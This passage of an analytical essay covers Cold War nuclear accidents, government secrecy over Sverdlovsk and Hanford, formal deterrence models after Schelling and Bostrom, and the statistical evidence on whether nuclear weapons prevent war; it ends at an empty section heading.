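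The Air Force said at the time that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*. Within weeks, Sandia's investigators knew that there had been. In a 1969 memo quoted by The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*, Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote that the bomb "did not possess adequate safety for the airborne alert role". The same type of switch had failed in other incidents. People around Goldsboro were exposed to this risk without knowing it. The physicist Ralph Lapp did say publicly that a single switch had prevented an explosion, and the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) repeated the claim, but Jones's memo became public only in 2013.

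After Goldsboro, the Air Force strengthened the B-52, and investigators urged it to speed up a modification already under way on the bombs. The Air Force kept flying armed patrols for seven more years. Bombers on airborne alert crashed in California in 1961, in Maryland in 1964 and at Palomares in Spain in 1966, where the conventional explosives in two bombs detonated and spread plutonium. Clean-up crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to the United States.

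The last crash was near Thule Air Base in Greenland on 21 January 1968. Someone had put extra seat cushions too close to a heat source, and the cabin filled with smoke. Six of the seven crew survived. The four bombs broke apart on the sea ice, and a clean-up involving 700 people removed 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated snow, ice and water.

Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory. After the crash, the Danish foreign minister announced that there were none in Greenland, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. But Sri Lanka Guardian's *Greenland's Nuclear Secret* (2025) reports that Danish officials had known about the flights and mostly ignored them, while American ambassadors played down the chance of an accident. The Nuclear Information Project's *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government Confirms Nuclear Weapons in Greenland*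 describes how Washington told the Danish government in 1995 that it had also kept weapons on the ground at Thule, beginning in 1958. The Danish government was therefore more involved than it claimed, but Greenlanders and the workers at the base had no such choice. Some former workers later feared that the contamination had made them ill.

The Thule accident could also have led to something much worse. The Nuclear Information Project's *Denmark's Thulegate* explains that the bomber was there to watch over a radar that would warn of a Soviet attack. If a bomb had exploded and destroyed the radar, American commanders might have thought a war had started. Sandia's engineers had warned in 1959 that an accident could cause this kind of mistake.

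Airborne alert ended the day after the crash. The Defense Department later cited the accidents, the cost and the arrival of missiles that could survive an attack. The crash probably decided the date, but the Air Force had already cut the patrols to four aircraft by 1966 because it had more missiles and better early warning. It had continued the patrols after Goldsboro, when bombers were still central to its plans.

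### The safety measures that arrived

Engineers developed the first coded locks for nuclear weapons more because of fears that the wrong person would use a bomb than because of crashes. By 1960 German fighter-bombers were carrying American bombs in West Germany, under an arrangement to share them in wartime. Burr (2014) recounts that a senior scientist from Los Alamos told an American soldier to shoot at the bombs if he feared that someone was about to misuse them. In October 1961, with more allied forces about to train on American weapons, Sandia's engineers recommended controls that required a code. The following year, President John F. Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe.

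The same engineers recommended a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon. Strategic Air Command already had a version of this for its bombers. Safety experts still thought it "too easy to arm a bomb", so they added a cockpit switch that required a second crew member to confirm the release.

After a review in the late 1960s, weapons designers responded to accidents like Palomares by turning to explosives that resist accidental detonation. With these, a fire or crash is less likely to set off a bomb's conventional explosive and scatter its plutonium. The review also set a new standard for the whole arsenal, that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation be no more than one in a million a year.

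The standard did little for weapons already in service. By the mid-1970s, Sandia's engineers couldn't say how likely some of these were to detonate in a severe accident. Senior officials reasoned that no accident had yet caused a nuclear explosion, and chose more studies and gradual replacement. In the 1980s, officials avoided questions about the warhead on a short-range missile that B-52s carried on ground alert. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the laboratory's directors testified to Congress and *The Washington Post* published the story. At the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney banned the missile from alert bombers in peacetime.

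### Can a careful organisation be reliable enough?

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers in California studied organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found leaders who put safety first, a lot of training and backup, and junior staff who could stop an operation when something looked wrong. If they are right, a government could run a nuclear arsenal safely without market pressure.

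Sagan tested the idea on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a worse record than it predicted, with organisations hiding errors, blaming individual operators and repeating mistakes. Some of the accident record supports him. A B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling tanker over Kentucky in 1959, and another B-52 collided with its tanker over Palomares in 1966. The armed services were also reluctant to give Sandia their accident data for the 1959 study.

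The Defense Department listed 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. This supports the case for careful organisations less strongly than it seems to, because even if every accident had carried a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through all 32 without one. Several of the bombs also had no nuclear core on board, so the lack of a nuclear explosion in those accidents is not evidence of safety.

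Sagan has the better argument about learning. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and sees its small mistakes straight away. People who look after nuclear weapons have much less experience of the accident they most need to prevent, so they depend on honest reports of near misses, which secrecy makes easier to suppress.

### What secrecy did at Sverdlovsk and Hanford

In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military facility, drifted over part of the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security police took away medical records. Health workers handed out antibiotics, but they also disinfected kitchens and collected meat for testing, which could not help people who had already breathed in the spores. Some victims fell ill weeks after the release, so an honest warning might have got them treated sooner.

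The cover story lasted for 13 years. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, found it plausible in the 1980s. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, Meselson and his colleagues found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility on the day of the leak. Secrecy also protected the weapons programme, which continued throughout those 13 years in breach of the 1972 treaty.

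The US government made plutonium for weapons at Hanford, in Washington State, from 1944 until the late 1980s. The plants released radioactive iodine, which settled on pasture and got into milk. In December 1949 officials deliberately released some in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plutonium plants. This form of iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so families could have avoided much of the danger by giving up fresh local milk for a few weeks, but nobody warned them. The public learned about the experiment in 1986, when the Department of Energy released thousands of pages of records under pressure from residents and journalists.

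There is no agreed count of deaths from Hanford's releases. The federally funded Hanford Thyroid Disease Study examined 3,440 people who had lived in the area as children and found no link between their thyroid disease and their estimated doses. Researchers had to reconstruct the doses decades later, so the estimates were uncertain and the study can't rule out some harm.

The latest official estimate for cleaning up Hanford is between $364 billion and $589 billion, with active work lasting until 2086, according to *Hanford Cleanup* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Even the lower figure is more than 20 times what the whole American nuclear power industry would owe after one reactor accident. About 55 million gallons of waste sit in 177 underground tanks, some of which are probably leaking. The government has spent $65 billion so far,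 according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE Report Says Hanford Cleanup Costs $72 Billion Above 2022 Estimate*.

### Would a market have done better?

The asbestos industry had customers, competitors and insurers, but it also hid the harm it caused. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to a lawyer at another, Johns-Manville, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". Buyers couldn't avoid a danger they didn't know about, and workers who breathed the dust often fell ill decades later.

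Lawsuits eventually ended the silence about asbestos. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for Clarence Borel, an insulation worker whom the manufacturers had failed to warn. Lawyers in later cases obtained the 1935 letter, and American use of asbestos fell steeply. Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because it expected more claims than it could pay. The trust that took over the claims ran short of money and paid victims a small fraction of what it owed them.

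A market would probably not have exposed Hanford any sooner. The asbestos letter stayed hidden for about 40 years and Hanford's 1949 experiment for 37. Asbestos victims did better in court, because they could demand a company's internal papers and a company can't classify them. They did worse on money, because Johns-Manville didn't have the assets to pay court judgments, whereas the US government can go on paying for Hanford for another 60 years.

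Courts, journalists and legislators applied much of the pressure for safety in both American cases, and they can do so without a market. Hanford's neighbours had no product to boycott, but they could petition for the records and take their story to a newspaper, two options that people in Sverdlovsk did not have in 1979.

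## When should deterrence work in theory?

Deterrence should work when a potential attacker expects to lose more from an attack than it would gain. A simple calculation shows what this depends on and why a threat that restrains a government may have no effect on a small group.

### One inequality

An attack pays if

s·G > q·r·C

Here s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and G is what the attacker gains if it does. Attribution, which has probability q, means the victim identifies the attacker with enough confidence to act. If that happens, r is the chance that the victim retaliates, and C is what the attacker would lose from the retaliation.

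Suppose a successful attack would be worth 100 to some government and has an 80% chance of working, so its expected gain is 80. Retaliation would do that government 1,000 worth of harm, and the victim would retaliate half the time if it knew who was responsible. If q is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, the expected punishment is 500 times q, which is more than 80 once q exceeds 0.16. Even a fairly low chance of being identified can deter an attack if the punishment is much larger than the gain.

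Deterrence by denial lowers s, for example with vaccines or missile defences, while deterrence by punishment raises q·r·C. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in 1959, and Yamashita uses it in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* to analyse how NATO planned to deter the Soviet Union. The table changes one number in the example at a time.

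| Change | Chance of attribution needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Defences halve the chance of success, to 40% | 8% |
| The victim is certain to retaliate | 8% |
| Retaliation costs the attacker 10,000 | 1.6% |
| Retaliation costs the attacker 200 | 80% |
| Retaliation costs the attacker 100 | Even certain attribution is not enough |

The extreme case of the last row is an attacker who doesn't mind dying. As C falls to zero, the right-hand side falls with it, however good the investigators are and however determined the victim is. Some people who are ready to die still care about a movement or a territory that retaliation could damage, so C isn't always zero for them. When C is zero, the only remaining option is denial, such as a vaccine, which works just as well whoever released the germ and whatever they hoped to achieve.

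The inequality also assumes that an actor who doesn't attack will be left alone. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, pointed out that a threat must come with an assurance, because the other side must know what will spare it harm as well as what will bring it. Suppose a government thinks it has a 30% chance of being blamed if it attacks and a 20% chance even if it does nothing. Attacking adds only ten percentage points to the risk, or 50 to the expected punishment, so the attack is worthwhile even though 30% is well above the 16% in the first example.

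### Knowing whom to punish

An outbreak of disease may be harder to trace than a missile, whose path shows roughly where it came from. Outsiders took 13 years to establish the source of the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Much of the recent theory of attribution comes from computer attacks, where this problem is far more common. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three mistakes that a victim can make.

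A defender can fail to detect an attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or local saboteurs. A defender can also blame the wrong party. In 1998 American officials suspected Iraq of breaking into military networks and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Finally, a defender can mistake something harmless for an attack. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but it was actually a test commissioned by the party's Michigan branch.

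An attacker's chance of being blamed also depends on how other attackers behave. In the model by Baliga and colleagues, when one attacker becomes more aggressive, it becomes a more likely suspect and the others become less likely ones. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more too. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, at a time when North Korea was already a natural suspect. Wolitzky told MIT News that retaliating against Russia and China after every attack would give North Korea and Iran "impunity".

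Better attribution can weaken deterrence. Suppose that after each attack the evidence leaves the victim 70% sure that a certain country did it, and that the victim retaliates whenever it is at least 60% sure. If that country is guilty, it always faces retaliation. Now suppose better forensics make the victim 95% sure in half of these cases and 45% sure in the rest. The victim no longer retaliates when it is 45% sure, so the guilty country escapes retaliation for about a third of its attacks. Innocent countries are safer, but attacking becomes more tempting. A government can avoid some of this loss of deterrence by committing to a policy in advance, although Baliga and colleagues found that the best policy may call for less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous.

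### Why anyone would believe the threat

Retaliation can't undo an attack and may provoke a second, worse one, so an attacker can reasonably suspect that the victim will reconsider retaliating. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. It is much harder for a country to convince others that it will risk its cities for an ally than that it will fight for its own territory.

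One way to make a threat credible is to give up the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight if the enemy keeps coming, and the enemy knows it. American soldiers stationed in Europe during the Cold War served a similar purpose, since a Soviet invasion would have drawn the United States into the war whether or not it still wanted to fight. A reputation for recklessness can also help. Schelling cited Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which the police leave a bomb-maker alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. Schelling doubted that a government which has to appear responsible could keep up such an act for long.

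*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes another kind of threat, one that "leaves something to chance". If one of two people in a boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe the threat. But if the first starts rocking the boat, the danger is real even though nobody has decided to drown. Similarly, a government can raise the chance of a war that neither side wants by sending troops into a disputed area or putting its forces on alert.

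A small chance of war is enough to deter an attacker if the war would be terrible. If a war would do the attacker 10,000 units of harm, a 5% risk of it carries an expected harm of 500 units, the same as a 50% chance of a reprisal that would do 1,000. The threat is easier to believe than a threat to go to war deliberately, because the government making it accepts only a 5% risk of disaster.

If this form of deterrence works, it does so by exposing everyone to a real risk of the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent. Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper further down. A country can slip on it despite its best efforts, and nobody can say exactly how likely a fall is. Getting through one crisis therefore doesn't show that the practice is safe. Schelling also saw that reducing the shared danger might weaken the threat, so this form of deterrence conflicts with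 the work of the Sandia engineers.

### Retaliation that survives the attack

A threat to retaliate does little to deter an attack that would destroy the weapons needed for retaliation. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a first strike, keeps the expected punishment high even if only a small force survives. If an attack destroyed 95% of a country's 200 warheads, the remaining ten could still devastate ten cities.

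*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explained why survivable nuclear forces can calm both sides. Steps one country takes to protect itself often make others less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Survivable nuclear forces are an exception because both countries can have them at once, and neither then gains by firing first, even though neither can stop the other's missiles. A country can also protect its weapons for much less than its rival would spend trying to become able to destroy them. By Jervis's figures, deterring a direct attack on the United States took less than 1% of national output.

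Weapons that a rival can destroy in their bases weaken deterrence, because their owner may have to use them early or lose them. Schelling compared this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to.

He worked out how much fear it takes. Say that peace is worth 1 to each side, striking first is worth 0.5, suffering a first strike is worth −0.5, and attacking at the same moment is worth 0. If one side thinks there is a probability P that the other will attack regardless, then

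waiting is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P

striking is worth 0.5(1 − P)

Striking becomes the better choice once P passes 50%. If the advantage of surprise were larger, with 0.9 and −0.9 in place of 0.5 and −0.5, the threshold would be 10%. The closer the payoff from a successful first strike is to the payoff from peace, the less suspicion it takes to start a war that both sides would rather avoid.

In Schelling's model, fear of attack changes nothing below a threshold. Above it, both sides attack, even if only one had reason to worry at first, because the other can foresee what it will do. The two sides' fears do not feed each other and grow gradually, as Schelling had thought they might. A country may therefore be safer if it makes its own forces worse at surprise attack or pays to improve its rival's warning system.

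Time matters for much the same reason. A country that can survive a surprise attack can wait to find out whether an alarm is real. It may also have months or years of warning, because building the forces for an attack usually takes time and is hard to hide. Jervis thought the great powers in 1914 felt they had no time, since each believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. This belief made them hurry, though it was wrong, because trenches and machine guns soon gave defenders the advantage.

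### A line both sides can see

Even a survivable force can't deter much if nobody knows what would trigger it. Schelling imagined a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with its feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No single step obviously deserves punishment, but before long the parents are calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

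Diplomats call dividing an attack into small moves "salami tactics". *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase to the 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have got his rivals to cut off ever larger slices of their own party. Suppose the attack worth 100 is divided into 20 moves worth 5 each, all made openly so that q is 1. With the same 80% chance of success, each move has an expected gain of 4. A loss of 1,000 from retaliation would deter a move if the chance of retaliation were above 0.4%. But hardly anyone would start a war over a loss of 5, so the chance may well be lower than that for each move in turn.

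A border or the first use of a nuclear weapon makes a good line for deterrence because both sides can tell when someone has crossed it. It would be much harder to tell when a rival's research has advanced faster than a set limit. This is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter one another's bids for dominance through AI by threatening sabotage. Schelling suggested that where the line is blurred, a reputation for occasionally overreacting may discourage people from testing it. That seems a dangerous substitute for a clear line, since it means sometimes punishing a rival that didn't know it had done anything wrong.

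A demand is also easier to define when it forbids something that hasn't happened yet. Schelling used "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, such as by withdrawing from a territory. An order to go back is less clear than an order to stay put, because it leaves open how far and by when. The side making the demand also has to start hurting the other and continue until they give in.

### What happens when there are many attackers

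All these calculations concern one potential attacker at a time. Suppose deterrence works well but imperfectly, so that each actor with a weapon still has a 0.1% chance of using it in any given year, perhaps through a miscalculation or a leader's breakdown. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n of them attacks is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 0.1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 0.9% with nine actors, the number of states that have nuclear weapons, and about 63% with a thousand. For the risk with a thousand actors to be as low as 0.9%, each would have to be more than a hundred times less likely to attack.

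Even with nine states, the same rate gives about a 36% chance of at least one attack over 50 years. These figures only illustrate how risk grows with the number of states. They don't estimate the risk of nuclear war, because real states aren't independent. A crisis between two of them raises the danger from both, and one attack may set off others.

Deterrence is even less reliable for a large population, because some people in it will have nothing to lose. If one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the consequences, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. At present, almost none of them could get a weapon that kills millions.

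### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world greatly strengthens its policing or its international government. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Bostrom claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false, but not that it is true.

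In the scenario Bostrom called "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with everyday materials. He thought it was luck that real nuclear weapons need rare material. If they didn't, secrecy would eventually fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate materials found in every home. Deterrence would fail too. Some people, whom Bostrom called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. A large population would include enough of them to destroy hundreds of cities, even if the police caught every culprit afterwards.

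Bostrom guessed that persuading half of these people to change their minds would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would take one determined user or thousands to cause a catastrophe, and halving the number of users makes little difference when the uncertainty is that wide.

"Safe first strike" is a danger from a few powerful states that have much to lose. Bostrom imagined a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and one explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much wider area. Neither superpower could then have counted on being able to retaliate. Whichever struck first would have escaped relatively unharmed, or believed it would, so fear alone could have started the war. This is Schelling's burglar problem with nearly the largest possible advantage from surprise.

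Bostrom's remedy for easy nukes was to make states able to stop almost any individual before an attack. His extreme version is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity and officers step in. He calculated that this would take less than 1% of world output if it cost about $140 per person a year. His remedy for safe first strike was an international authority strong enough to make every state give up the weapons and accept inspection, or to hold a stock of them itself. Some dangers would need both remedies, since a single state that declined to watch its citizens could become the source of a pandemic. Bostrom also argued that the world might have to build the surveillance system before a dangerous discovery is made, because the first use could follow within days.

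He acknowledged that surveillance on this scale could protect a dictatorship from rebellion or push people into conformity, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He left open whether the protection would be worth these risks.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, germs and computer hacking are letting small groups do more and more damage, as people often claim. He also worried that planning around very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy.

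A lack of past harm is weak evidence about a discovery nobody has made yet, though Hanson was right to ask for data. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) describes a planet covered in magnesium dust under an atmosphere of carbon dioxide. Fire would be practically unknown there, and the inhabitants would see no worrying trend until one of them learned enough chemistry to start a fire that consumed everything. Nielsen also sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such discoveries are extremely unlikely, and thinks that many disputes about catastrophic risk depend on which of the two hypotheses people believe. He doesn't decide between them, but he wants any protection to preserve most of the benefits of a liberal society, and he sketches a form of surveillance that would be provably beneficial.

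Hanson's worry about extreme cases applies more strongly to the Panopticon, because even a very good one might not stop enough attacks. If 8,000 people tried to attack and the police stopped 99.9% of them, eight would get through. The world could survive the loss of eight cities, but a single release of a sufficiently deadly and contagious germ might end civilisation. The system would also give enormous power to governments, including ones that have hidden weapons programmes and lied to their own citizens about accidents. Bostrom's more modest suggestions are easier to defend on present evidence. They include background checks for staff in some biological laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that fewer people own the machines that make it.

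### A checklist

The conditions for deterrence can make up for one another only to a degree. Their effects multiply, so doubling the punishment compensates for halving the chance of attribution, but if any factor is zero, strengthening the others doesn't help. Someone who has nothing to lose, or who is sure of never being found, has no reason to fear retaliation, however large the arsenal.

| Condition | Why deterrence needs it | A case where it fails |
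|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Small individual risks stay small when added together | Thousands of people can make the weapon |
| Actors with something to lose | Retaliation has to cost them more than they gain | An attacker who wants to die |
| Attribution | The guilty expect punishment and the innocent don't | An outbreak that could be natural |
| Survivable retaliation | Striking first doesn't remove the punishment | Missiles that a rival can destroy in their bases |
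| A visible line | Both sides know what would trigger the threat | A long series of small encroachments |
| Time to respond | Leaders can check an alarm before acting on it | Forces that must fire within minutes or be lost |

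## What does the record show about deterrence?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki on 9 August 1945. Deterrence probably explains part of this, but nobody can say how much, because nuclear crises are rare and other explanations fit many of the same facts. The evidence from chemical weapons is easier to interpret. Fear of retaliation seems to have helped prevent the use of gas on European battlefields in the Second World War. In Syria, the punishment for using gas was too weak and uncertain to deter it.

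### Explanations for the absence of nuclear war

Deterrence can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons against each other during the decades when each could destroy the other. It does less to explain why neither used them against opponents who had none, even in wars they lost, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes such cases to a nuclear taboo, a widespread moral aversion that has made using the bomb close to unthinkable. Practical considerations could also explain them, since nuclear weapons are little use against guerrillas who live among the population, and American presidents had to consider how the Soviet Union or China would react.

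The peace may also have causes other than nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2013) point out that conventional war between great powers is already very destructive, and that most nuclear-armed states are not close neighbours. Some of the peace may also be luck, since there have been false alarms that could have led to war.

All of these could be partly true, which makes them hard to separate. In *A History of Things That Didn't Happen* (2021), the historian Francis Gavin describes the history of nuclear weapons as mostly a history of things that haven't happened.

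### Do nuclear-armed states fight each other less?

Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) compared many pairs of countries, year by year, and found that the odds of war were much lower when both countries had nuclear weapons. Disputes and wars were more likely when only one did. Bell and Miller's *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) puts Rauchhaus's estimate at a 2.7-million-fold reduction in the chance of war between two nuclear states.

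Bell and Miller reran the analysis with the original data and code, and traced the size of this figure to a computational error. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) sets out the counts behind the figure, which make the error easier to understand. Each observation is one pair of countries in one year.

| | Observations with a war | Observations without a war |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries have nuclear weapons | 0 | 805 |
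| All other pairs | 62 | 454,752 |

The top row contains no wars, so these numbers can't show whether the bomb makes war ten times or a million times less likely. The best-fitting estimate for that row is that war is impossible, so the figure the software reports depends on where it stops calculating.

The absence of wars between nuclear pairs is also weaker evidence than it looks. The other pairs had a war about once in every 7,300 observations. At that rate, 805 observations would produce about 0.11 wars, so there would be a 90% chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect. But most pairs in the data are countries like Bolivia and Nepal, which have little reason to fight, while the nuclear pairs include the United States and the Soviet Union. If nuclear pairs were naturally ten times as prone to war as the average, the chance of seeing no wars would still be about one in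 three. It would fall to 5% only if they were about 27 times as prone, which could be true of such bitter rivals. The record leans towards deterrence, but how far depends on a guess about how often these rivals would have fought without nuclear weapons.

The data contain no war between two nuclear states. Bell and Miller used a statistical correction for this empty cell and concluded that nuclear pairs are not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs. This doesn't mean that the weapons have no effect. In its simplest form, the correction adds half a case to every cell, which raises the rate of war from zero to 0.06% for nuclear pairs, compared with 0.01% for other pairs. Beiser-McGrath shows that the method can therefore make nuclear weapons appear to cause wars.

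A decision about what counts as a war can have the same effect. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-administered Kashmir, and the fighting lasted more than two months. The Correlates of War project, a standard source for such studies, lists it as a war. Moving that one case into the empty cell would make the rate of war for nuclear pairs about nine times that of other pairs.

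Results for smaller conflicts are no more settled. The "stability–instability paradox" is the idea that two states feel freer to fight small wars once they are sure that neither will start a nuclear one. Rauchhaus found support for it, but Bell and Miller found little after accounting for how often the two countries had fought before they got the bomb. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, attribute the mixed results to researchers overlooking indirect conflict, which they find is significantly more common between nuclear-armed states.

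*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh 2023) offers more direct evidence for deterrence. It reanalyzes work by Bell and Miller, who had found that nuclear-armed states get into more low-level conflicts with countries that lack the bomb. That result was fragile. Suh's finding that other countries were less likely to start military disputes with nuclear-armed states held up better, but it is only a tendency. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both attacks were on disputed territory, where a threat of nuclear retaliation would have been hard to believe.

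Countries choose whether to build nuclear weapons, and those with dangerous enemies have more reason to, so a higher rate of conflict among nuclear states wouldn't show that the weapons caused it. India and Pakistan, for example, had fought three wars before either had a usable arsenal, so their later conflicts don't show that nuclear weapons made things worse. All these studies share this problem, and more careful statistics can't remove it. Their results could also overstate how well nuclear weapons prevent war, if governments that can afford a nuclear programme tend to have other reasons for avoiding a major war.

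### Do nuclear threats win concessions?

States would want nuclear weapons much more if the weapons could also force a rival to make concessions. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. In their book, *Standoffs*, they counted a threat as successful if the target met every demand before the threatening state used force.

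Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. When only the state making the threat had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16%. After Sechser and Fuhrmann controlled for conventional strength, the stakes and past conflict, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear states was no longer statistically significant. Nuclear-armed states made only ten successful threats in all. Perkovich (2017) notes in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* that three of these were the same event, in which the United States, Britain and France jointly made Serb forces pull their heavy weapons back from Sarajevo.

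Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that the nuclear threats fail because carrying them out would make no sense. A nuclear strike can't free hostages, and it might destroy the territory the attacker wants. When North Korea captured the American spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968, it had little to lose by releasing the crew, but it ignored American threats. Hardly anyone could have believed that Washington would start a nuclear war over one ship.

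The evidence the researchers could find went against the idea that nuclear states fail more often because they take on harder cases. About 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or who should govern a country, compared with 72% of other states' demands. The researchers accept that a definitive test would require assigning nuclear weapons to states at random.

Comparing success rates can still miss an advantage, because some states may demand more than others. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, gives an example in which strong states demand 90% of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30%, and each succeeds half the time. On average, the strong states gain 45% and the weak ones 15%. Sechser and Fuhrmann's measure of high stakes doesn't fully solve this problem, because two demands for territory can involve very different amounts of it.

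The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a different result by comparing nuclear states with one another. He found that the state with the larger arsenal tended to win crises, and he defended the finding on Duck of Minerva as "strong and unambiguous". Higgins et al. counter in *Survivability Not Superiority* that this link depends heavily on how researchers classify a few cases. They found that a second-strike capability was associated with winning, although they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so little data. Their result is still what deterrence theory would predict, since a state that can retaliate after any attack gains little from extra warheads.

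Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both camps have overlooked which governments end up in a crisis. Governments can see how many warheads a rival has, and those that expect to lose can back out early. Those that remain are well matched, so warhead counts won't predict the winner. Nuclear weapons should matter more when a threat surprises the target. This objection is persuasive and weakens any general claim that nuclear threats do or don't work.

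### How strong is the taboo?

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a representative sample of Americans whether they would prefer a nuclear or a conventional strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about half did. This suggests that many Americans do not consider the use of nuclear weapons unthinkable.

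Four years later, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked people to imagine a ground war against Iran that resembled Truman's situation in 1945. The United States could continue the invasion and lose 20,000 soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. According to War on the Rocks, most people preferred an air strike that killed 100,000 Iranian civilians to the invasion, whether the bombs were conventional or nuclear. Fewer than half preferred a nuclear strike that killed two million. But The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that just over 59% would support a president who ordered that strike, about the same share as for the strike that killed 100,000. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this was the study's "most shocking finding".

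Other researchers have since used versions of the same scenario. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery found that people were less willing to approve the bombing if the survey first got them thinking about ethics and the laws of war. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on a series of online experiments that began in 2019, and warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid using nuclear weapons.

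These surveys are good evidence that the American public would not stop a president from using nuclear weapons. They are weaker evidence about presidents, who would face the consequences and would hear from generals and allies before deciding. Press, Sagan and Valentino suggested that elites might not differ much from the public, but later research has found significant gaps. People may also observe the taboo more from fear of the consequences than from conscience, which would make part of it a form of deterrence. In the 2013 study, people who opposed nuclear use mostly worried that it would set a precedent for attacks on the United States or its allies. Perkovich likewise thinks that the expected international consequences of using nuclear weapons first are the main reason threats to use them so rarely work.

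### False alarms and survivors

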